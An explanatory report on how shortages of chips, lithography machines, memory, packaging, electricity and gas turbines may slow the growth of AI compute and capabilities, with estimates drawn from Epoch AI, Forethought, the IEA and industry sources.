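# How much physical-world bottlenecks slow AI capability growth

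## What does AI progress need from the physical world?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, but it runs on hardware that people must build from mined materials, connect and power. A company trains a large AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it does its tasks well. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, working together for months in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. Researchers disagree about how much these physical needs slow the growth of AI's abilities. Some expect shortages of chips, power, laboratories and machines to hold progress back for decades, while others expect them to delay it by a few years. Both groups use the term "bottleneck" for an input whose scarcity limits output even when every other input is plentiful.

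The supply chain for AI models begins with quartz. Furnace crews heat quartz or quartzite sand with carbon in an electric arc furnace to make silicon about 98% pure. Chemical plants then turn the silicon into a gas, distil it and deposit it as a solid with only traces of impurities, as MKS's *Silicon Wafer Production* describes. China makes almost 80% of the world's silicon materials, according to *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026). A machine melts the purified silicon in a quartz crucible and pulls out a single crystal at a few centimetres an hour, and saws cut the crystal into thin discs called wafers. The crucible needs unusually pure quartz, which two companies produce around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) finds no economic substitute for this quartz in most of its uses. Engineers at firms such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon spend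 a year or more designing a chip. Nearly all of these firms send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them onto wafers in factories called fabs, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. The most advanced printing machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Machines carry out almost all of the several hundred steps inside a fab, but engineers and technicians oversee and maintain them, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie). Advanced packaging then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron that supply data as fast as the processor needs it. A few thousand construction workers build a data centre, and technicians fill it with cabinets of up to 72 processors, each of which uses over 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, according to Epoch AI's *What you need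 to know about AI data centers*. Researchers then start a training run there, which produces a model some months later.

### Effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, running or experimenting with AI systems. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research group Epoch AI (last updated November 2026). The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

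Algorithmic progress is improvement in software that achieves the same capability with less compute. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years before, yet it does far better on a standard test of general knowledge. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI estimated from such comparisons that the compute needed for a given score had fallen by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Other methods give different estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about 9-fold a year for the models with the best software of their day, with a range of 3 to 40. The Epoch AI researcher's best guess, which includes gains from better training data, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

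The estimates vary so widely because making one requires knowing when each model came out, how capable it was and how much compute went into it. Companies often don't disclose the compute, and models soon score near the maximum on any test that could be used to compare them over many years.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the computation, a company's existing chips can do the work of three times as many. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about 10-fold a year and calls that conservative. Epoch AI estimates 5-fold annual growth for training compute, and one of its researchers estimates 10-fold for software, which together would make 50-fold.

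Suppose, in round numbers, that compute grows 4-fold a year and software efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute growth falls to 2-fold, effective compute grows 6-fold a year. Because this growth compounds, its speed is best measured in doublings, which fall from 3.58 a year to 2.58. Halving the annual growth factor therefore slows progress on a logarithmic scale by about 28%. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a capability step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 corresponds to roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute. Such a step would take 2.8 years at the faster pace and 3.9 at the slower.

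The result depends a lot on how fast software is assumed to improve. The same fall in compute growth slows progress by 19% if software improves 10-fold a year, and by a third if it improves 2-fold.

All this arithmetic assumes that software progress does not depend on compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the multiplication works only if a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt that this condition holds. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 6-fold to 26-fold when the training run was thirty times larger. Extrapolating to the largest models, the paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gain, measured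 in doublings, to improvements whose benefit grows with scale.

If that share held in the worked example, slower growth in compute would also slow most of the software gains. Effective compute would grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 6-fold, and progress would be 47% slower instead of 28%. There are two reasons not to rely on the higher figure. The largest experiments were roughly 100,000 times smaller than the scale they are meant to describe, as the researcher at Epoch AI notes, and models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Still, at these growth rates, 28% looks like the low end of the likely slowdown.

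### Delay, rate and ceiling

People who say that hardware will "slow AI down" can mean quite different things, and the differences matter more as one looks further ahead.

Some physical needs delay progress. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years. If companies order far enough ahead, this lead time, the wait between ordering a plant and having it in use, delays the growth of capacity without slowing it.

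Other physical needs slow the rate of progress. Training compute has doubled about every five months and the output of AI chips only about every nine, and training cannot outpace chip production indefinitely. Part of the gap comes from the length of training runs, which Epoch AI finds has grown 1.4-fold a year. Runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and on the current trend frontier developers will reach that point around 2027. Another part comes from the leading companies' growing share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In an analysis of who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI argues that once a few companies hold most of the supply, their compute can grow little faster than total production unless the whole industry speeds up. Chip shortages would then directly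 slow AI progress.

The known ceilings on growth are far off. Forethought estimates that chips could become about a million times better before they reach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use. It also estimates that the energy available on Earth would allow about 100,000 times as much chip production. But growth could hit a much lower ceiling if some input stays fixed and nothing can replace it.

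A two-year delay sets AI progress back by two years over any longer period, but the loss from a slowdown grows with time. The 28% slowdown in the worked example removes 1.4 years of progress over five years and 5.6 over twenty. A ceiling has no effect until growth nears it, and after that it prevents further growth.

### Complements and substitutes

How much a scarce input limits AI progress depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Different sources of electricity substitute well for each other. For example, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on gas generators at the site and connect to the grid later. Processors and memory don't substitute well for each other, so a company with a warehouse full of processors but no high-bandwidth memory has no working AI chips.

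Economists put a number on this, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. The usual formula for output Y from two inputs, here compute K and research labour L, is

$$Y=\left[a\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. (At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, and economists use its limiting form, in which output is a weighted product of the two inputs.)

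With equal weights, one unit of each input gives one unit of output. If AI systems then raise research labour to 100 units while the stock of chips stays at one, output rises to about 30 when σ = 2. When σ = 0.5, output rises only to 1.98, and the fixed stock of chips keeps it below 2 however much labour is added.

Every value of σ below 1 implies a ceiling of this kind, but the ceiling's height depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.9, the hundredfold rise in labour raises output about 7-fold, and the ceiling is 512-fold. We therefore need to know how strongly compute and research labour complement each other, not only that they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same formula to the many separate tasks that make up AI research, and assumes that σ is between 0 and 1, so that the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. There are few estimates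 of σ for AI research, and they disagree.

### Three feedback loops

So far we have taken the growth rates as given, as if people would keep supplying chips and ideas at a set pace. But AI systems may come to supply both. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement.

In the software loop, AI systems take over the work of researchers at AI companies. They find better training methods and produce better data, which leads to better AI systems that continue the work. If this loop alone rapidly accelerated progress while the stock of chips stayed fixed, the result would be a software-only intelligence explosion. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories produces more powerful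 chips. The chip production loop adds factories. Robots and AI systems would do all the labour, from mining the raw materials to building and running the fabs.

| Loop | Physical inputs | Time lag | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Existing chips, data centres and electricity | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
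| Chip technology | Also hardware experiments, refitted fabs and newly printed chips | Many months | About 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Also minerals, energy, machine tools, robots and new fabs | Years | About 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The percentages are Forethought's rough judgements. They leave out regulation and war, and assume that AI already does all the work in the relevant loop. They depend on whether doubling a loop's inputs more than doubles its output. If it does, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds of acceleration are close to even. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, unless the difficulty of extracting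 minerals and other natural resources rises faster than technology improves.

The feedback loop that needs the least from the physical world therefore completes each cycle fastest, but it is also the most likely to die out. The loop most likely to keep accelerating has to wait for buildings to be constructed. Lead times do more harm inside a loop than elsewhere. Companies can order ahead when they know what they will need, but a loop cannot use a fab's output to build the next fab until the first one exists. A three-year wait in each cycle thus lowers the rate of growth as well as delaying it.

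Forethought argues that the waits will shrink, because the loops with short lags will run first and produce AI systems that find faster ways to build. How much they shrink depends on how much software improves before its progress stalls. In one scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the hardware loops start slowly. In another, it improves a millionfold or more within months, which cuts the lags enough for chip technology and chip production to take off before the software gains run out.

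## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow?

Every forecast of AI compute depends on an estimate of how many chips the semiconductor industry can make. AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the calculation in an AI data centre, need printed silicon, stacked memory and a package that joins them, so the industry has to expand several kinds of factory together. Packaging plants have recently almost doubled their output each year. Fabs, the factories that print the silicon, depend on a printing machine that only one company makes, and it builds little more than one a week.

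### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, while memory chips store data. Fabs make the silicon for an AI accelerator about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Epoch AI estimates that fabs produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers in the twelve months when they were making the silicon for 2025's accelerators.

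Inside the fab, machines build up each chip in layers. For each layer, they deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, etch away the unwanted material and clean the surface. The projection step is called lithography. Dylan Patel, of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, explained how it limits AI in a podcast interview in early 2026. A wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the generation that most new accelerators use, goes through about 70 rounds of lithography. About 20 of them need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can draw the finest lines.

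Only ASML sells EUV machines, at $300 million to $400 million each. Each machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and optics from the German company Zeiss direct the light towards the wafer. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that by 30% in 2027 and was looking into a further 30% for 2028.

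A data centre with a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators, which Nvidia planned to release in late 2026, needs about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory, by Patel's figures. Each 3-nanometre wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, which makes 1.1 million, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. One EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 exposures a year. A gigawatt of accelerators would occupy about three and a half machines for a year.

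The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research supply many of the machines for deposition and etching. Both have long queues of orders, according to HardverFokusz.hu's Hungarian report *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* ("TSMC has run out of free capacity", 2026). Applied Materials ended its 2025 financial year with $15 billion of orders, $7.1 billion of them for chipmaking systems. In September 2026 Lam held $2.66 billion of deferred revenue for tools it had yet to deliver. These sums are an imperfect guide to waiting times. For example, ASML's backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025 equals only about ten months of the sales it expects for 2026.

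SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron build high-bandwidth memory from DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. High-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of data, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), and the ratio could approach four with the generation that entered production in 2026. Accelerators also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13–14%.

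Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026 and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

Advanced packaging starts about eight weeks before an accelerator ships. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which holds far denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but outside estimates and press reports put it at about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, a nearly fivefold increase in two years. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a report by the Taiwanese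 outlet TechNews, puts capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and says that TSMC plans 260,000 by 2028. Chip designers can also use the packaging companies Amkor and ASE, or a rival method from Intel.

Testing comes last. Machines, mostly from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States, run electrical signals through the chips to find the faulty ones. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that chips TSMC prints in Arizona have had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

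### Why fabs and tools take years

TSMC has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free space where chipmaking machines stand, so it must put up new buildings before it can install many more machines. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build, while Intel's range is three to five. Amazon, by contrast, has built a data centre in eight months.

TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Because of this delay, Wei told investors that January, he expected the money to add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027 and a significant amount only in 2028 and 2029. Until then TSMC can get somewhat more out of its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometre lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some layers of the work to other fabs. ASML also sells upgrades that make older machines faster.

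Toolmakers also face delays. An EUV machine has four main parts: the light source, made in San Diego; the stage that holds the mask, made in Connecticut; and the wafer stage and optics, made in Europe. Each part has its own complex supply chain. A bigger assembly hall would help ASML little if Zeiss could not supply more optics. Patel argues that the companies in these chains have not tried to expand on a large scale, because they have lived through booms and busts and don't believe the highest forecasts of AI demand. When they do expand, it takes a long time.

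Even when ASML speeds up production, the number of EUV machines in use rises slowly, because each year's output is small compared with the existing stock. Patel counted 250 to 300 machines in early 2026 and expected about 700 by the end of the decade, when ASML would be making a little over 100 a year. ASML now plans to raise output by 30% twice, from 65 machines to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, which would take it past 100 about two years earlier than he forecast. If output then stayed at 110, there would be about 755 machines in 2030, only 8% more than he expected.

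Seven hundred EUV machines could still produce enough accelerators for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year if they made nothing else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of all the AI chips it had counted, equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, at just over 10 gigawatts before cooling and other overheads. The supply of EUV machines is therefore more likely to slow the growth of compute this decade than to stop it.

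### How the shortage moved

The scarcest input has changed about once a year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. That shortage eased as TSMC expanded. High-bandwidth memory then became scarce during 2025, as US designers moved to chips that use more of it.

Advanced logic was easier to get in those years, because phones and computers used most of it and AI companies could outbid their makers. This changed in 2026, when most of the main accelerator families moved to the 3-nanometre process within a few months of each other. Wei said in January that cloud companies had secured their electricity years ahead and had told him that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. (Whether power is really so plentiful is a question for the next section.)

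By June the shortage had reached TSMC's own suppliers. After the company's annual meeting on 4 June, Wei said that demand had outstripped supply and that chipmaking equipment was also scarce. Equipment makers had told him that they were short of components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also warned shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet demand (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*).

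TSMC kept raising its forecast of the equipment it would need for 2026. At a trade show in September, a senior vice-president of the company said the forecast had reached 1.5 times its end-of-2025 level by the first quarter and 1.9 times by July (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply*, 2026). TSMC was by then building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

In October ASML said its planned output for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of customer demand. It began looking for ways to expand by more than the 30% it had been considering for 2028, and some customers asked about orders for 2029 and 2030 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026).

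At a December ceremony for the next phase of TSMC's Arizona site, Wei told customers and toolmakers that TSMC had no extra wafers to offer, according to Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*. He blamed the equipment suppliers, saying "they did not give us enough tools" (Edser, 2026, *'They did not give us enough tools'*).

Wei has an interest in blaming his suppliers, and his account leaves out TSMC's part in the shortage. In March, Chiam and colleagues had traced the wafer shortage to a lack of cleanroom space, which TSMC has to build. TSMC's investment fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as spending on AI data centres took off, so toolmakers had little reason to expand. When orders came, they nearly doubled within months, and toolmakers could hardly have kept up because their own suppliers had to build complex parts first. Still, ASML's warning supports Wei's main point that new buildings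 alone will not end the shortage in 2027 or 2028, because there will not be enough machines to fill them.

### How fast the stock of AI chips is growing

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of these had not yet been installed, and probably between 12 and 16 million were running.

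The total computing power of AI chips tripled during 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that it has grown by an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes 2023, when Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled. Growth has since slowed. The computing power added in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, and the latest growth rate for quarterly sales, quoted earlier, is 2.5-fold a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected total computing power to roughly triple again that year, which would bring it to about 60 million H100-equivalents.

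Part of this growth comes from better chips and part from more of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that computing power per unit of chip area rises 1.35-fold a year and the quantity of chips 1.65-fold, or about 2.25-fold combined. The forecast has held up well so far. It reaches 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Working backward at 2.25-fold a year gives just under 20 million at the end of 2025, which almost exactly matches Epoch AI's count.

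The same split applies to 2025. If chips improved 1.35-fold and sales of computing power grew 2.7-fold, the industry must have used about twice as much silicon for AI as the year before. As a rough check, average CoWoS packaging capacity also about doubled, from about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 to about 54,000 in 2025.

An estimate based on spending is lower. The largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together imply 2.2-fold annual growth. The recent trend of 2.5-fold falls between the estimates. At that pace, with chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the industry needs about 1.85 times as many AI wafers each year as the year before.

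### Moving wafers away from phones

No fab company expands by 85% a year. Much of the extra silicon for AI has come from production lines that used to make chips for phones and personal computers, and this source will run out.

The supply of 3-nanometre wafers that AI can take from other products is already running low. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, including those for the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers. They forecast 86% for 2027. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, that rise would increase AI's supply 1.4-fold, and taking the remaining 14% would then add only another sixth.

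Phone chips account for 437,000 of the 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. If all of them went to AI instead, they would make accelerators for about 8 gigawatts of data centres, at Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving 5% of these wafers to AI would produce about 100,000 more Rubin accelerators. Moving 25%, which they call a more extreme scenario, would produce about 700,000. Both estimates assume there is enough memory and packaging.

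Other production lines have more capacity to divert to AI chips. The four big AI chip designers used only about 12% of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers for accelerators in 2025. Memory is in between. According to Chiam and colleagues, high-bandwidth memory makes up a little under 9% of DRAM demand measured in data, but takes up about 22% of DRAM wafers because it needs about three times the wafer area per unit of data.

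For each kind of wafer, the table shows how much AI's supply would grow if all production went to AI, and how long this shift alone could sustain growth of 85% a year with total production fixed.

| Type of wafer | AI's share | Largest possible gain for AI | Years of growth at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3-nanometre, 2026 | Just under 60% | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |
| TSMC 3-nanometre, 2027 forecast | 86% | 1.2-fold | 0.2 |
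| All 3- to 5-nanometre logic, 2025 | About 12% | 8-fold | 3.4 |
| DRAM, 2026 | About 22% | 4.5-fold | 2.4 |

Total production is growing, which lengthens these times. If advanced logic capacity rises by a quarter each year, AI's wafer use could keep growing by 85% a year until about 2029 and still leave 40% of the wafers for phones, computers and everything else. That date is probably optimistic, because the 12% leaves out the other chips in AI servers. Companies also can't quickly move an accelerator to whichever line has room, since getting a chip design working on a new process can take years. On the other hand, phone makers are moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, and accelerators will later follow and compete for those wafers too.

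Memory supply could end the shift sooner. AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's next generation has three times as much ordinary DRAM per general-purpose processor. A 25% fall in shipments of phones and other consumer devices would free DRAM with a data capacity equal to nearly 80% of 2026's demand for high-bandwidth memory. But high-bandwidth memory takes more wafer area to hold the same amount of data, so the fall would raise its supply by only about 27%. Chiam and colleagues expect a fall of 10–15% and think memory makers have already planned for it.

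Once AI has taken what it can from other products, its supply of wafers can grow only as fast as total capacity. ASML's plans would increase the number of EUV machines in use by about 25% a year through 2028. If chips also improve 1.35-fold a year, sales of AI computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months instead of the current nine. The reported plan to double packaging capacity over two years points to a similar slowdown. Capacity would grow 41% a year, enough for sales of computing power to grow about 1.9-fold. Both figures could be somewhat too low, because new EUV machines work faster than old ones and Intel and others will add packaging lines.

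If software efficiency still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 5-fold a year at the lower of these rates, compared with 7.5-fold if chip sales kept growing at their current rate. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, AI progress would be about a fifth slower. The leading AI companies have increased their training compute 5-fold a year, partly by increasing their share of the world's chips. If that share stopped rising and chip supply grew at the lower rate, their progress would slow by about 40%.

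### Caution and high prices

A shortage this profitable should lead to more factories, and to some extent it has. The EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of accelerators cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, so buyers could pay several times as much for the machines with little effect on the total. TSMC's investment rose from $41 billion in 2025 to a planned $52–56 billion in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* later reported that it was heading towards $64 billion. Wei expects the supply chain to find a balance because companies "do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year".

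But TSMC and ASML, the two companies that matter most, have not let prices rise to match demand. TSMC told its shareholders in June that it would keep prices stable. According to Patel, ASML has never raised the price of a machine by more than the machine's capability improved. Customers therefore compete by ordering early and signing contracts they cannot cancel. Nvidia did this before Google, and when Google asked TSMC for more wafers, it could get perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

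Memory makers have raised their prices sharply. Ordinary DRAM became so expensive that by March 2026 it earned them about as much as high-bandwidth memory or more, which weakened their incentive to switch wafers to memory for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chip companies to have to offer memory makers more when they negotiate 2027 supply.

The suppliers have good reasons to be careful. A chip manufacturer spends nearly all its money on buildings and machines, so its costs barely fall if customers disappear. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about the investment and that careless spending would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent months asking his customers, and their customers, whether the demand was real. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies behind it. Epoch AI sees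 no guarantee that this spending will keep growing quickly after 2026, but a fab that TSMC starts now won't open until 2028 or 2029.

Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution about adding capacity only moves the risk to the cloud companies. If TSMC builds too little, it gives up some revenue, but the cloud companies lose far more in sales of AI services. Asking TSMC to build more will not help, since it has already decided against risking excess capacity. On this view, only competition would persuade it to build more, so the cloud companies should help make Intel or Samsung a real alternative. This would also take years, because designers must adapt their chips to a new process and accept that it may turn out worse.

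Customers could also change TSMC's calculation by taking on more of the risk. The offers to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and the inquiries about ASML machines for 2030 suggest that some are willing to.

High prices and prepayments can do little to increase supply before 2028, because most of the fabs and machines for that period are already on order. Even after that, their effect would have to be enormous to maintain the current pace of growth. Suppose that at the end of 2027, when about 425 EUV machines should be in use, AI chips could take no more manufacturing capacity from other products. To keep sales of AI computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry would then need about 360 more machines in 2028, more than three times the 110 in ASML's plan. Even if ASML doubled that plan, growth would slow to about twofold.

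## How fast can electricity and data centres be added?

Builders can turn empty land into a working AI data centre in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but a connection to the electricity grid can take five to ten years. AI companies have avoided much of this wait, mostly by generating electricity from gas on site. As of late 2026, chips are probably in shorter supply than electricity, although some of the industry's best-known executives have said the opposite.

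### What a large site needs

Power plants generate the electricity and high-voltage transmission lines carry it towards the site, where transformers lower the voltage and switchgear controls the current. Less than half of the power goes to the AI chips (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026). Much of the rest runs the cooling. Liquid flows through metal plates in the server cabinets, picks up heat and passes it to water, which releases it outdoors. Construction crews build all of this (a later section covers the shortage of electricians and other tradespeople).

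Most of the waiting times below come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA). The times for buildings and transmission lines come from Epoch AI.

| What the site needs | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| Building and cooling, hundreds of megawatts | 1–2 years |
| Building and cooling, a gigawatt or more | 1–3 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
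| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |
| New transmission lines in the United States | About 10 years |

A developer can order most of these at once, so the total wait is close to the longest single wait rather than the sum. Some American estimates are longer than those in the table. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for transformers at four or five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom, and S&P Global finds queues of six years or more for grid connections in key markets. Oracle's Larry Ellison spoke of up to 20 buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but The Information reported that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready.

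In China, chips limit data centres more than electricity does. NYU DRI notes that the country makes more transformers and switchgear than any other, so its developers probably wait less for them. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony that Chinese companies lack compute because of American export controls, weaker domestic chips and less capital. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Spencer and Singh report that China's president warned against overinvestment and that developers cancelled many projects.

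A gigawatt can run roughly 400,000 to 460,000 current Nvidia processors, if a cabinet of 72 draws 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per processor. Cooling and electrical losses add about 20% at the largest cloud companies' sites and 40% elsewhere, according to the default values in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which brings the total to 2.2 to 2.5 kilowatts per processor. Storage and network cabinets also use power, so the actual number would be somewhat lower. The older H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts with everything included, so a gigawatt could run about 590,000 of them, but each does much less work.

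### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Spencer and Singh expect them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's demand. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025, and Spencer and Singh expect it to triple to 465 TWh by 2030.

Epoch AI's figures look much higher. It estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI counts capacity, the most that sites could draw at one moment, while 465 TWh is the energy used over a year, which averages 53 gigawatts. Experts whom Epoch AI consulted in 2024 thought that data centres use 40–50% of their rated capacity on average.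 At that rate, an average of 53 gigawatts needs 106 to 133 gigawatts of capacity, though AI sites may run closer to their limit, which would lower this range. Epoch AI's forecast is still the higher one, because its 100 gigawatts covers only the United States. Under either forecast, grid operators have to plan for the increase years ahead.

Construction has been faster than the waiting times suggest. Spencer and Singh, who track sites by satellite, found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of at least doubling each year.

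### Getting round the grid

The quickest way to avoid waiting for a grid connection is to generate power on site. xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis in 122 days by bringing in gas turbines. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. By June 2026, American developers had plans for 47 gigawatts of on-site gas power, according to Kauf's IEA slide presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of these projects. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030.

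On a grid, hundreds of power plants can cover for one that fails. A data centre that runs on its own gas plant needs spare generators instead, and Spencer and Singh calculate that it must install 30–70% more capacity than it uses. It is also hard for generators to match an AI data centre's demand, which can swing by more than half of the centre's rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Operators add batteries to smooth these swings.

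Buyers also have to wait for gas turbines. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, counted orders for 110 gigawatts of turbines at the end of 2025, while the world's factories could make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*). Some developers have turned to second-hand machines. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had firm orders for 53 gigawatts in July 2026 and reservations for another 63, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). It was about to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year and planned to reach 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output grows steadily between those dates, filling its existing orders and reservations would take until about the end of 2030. The company was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy,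 a rival with a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts, quoted waits of three years or more in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

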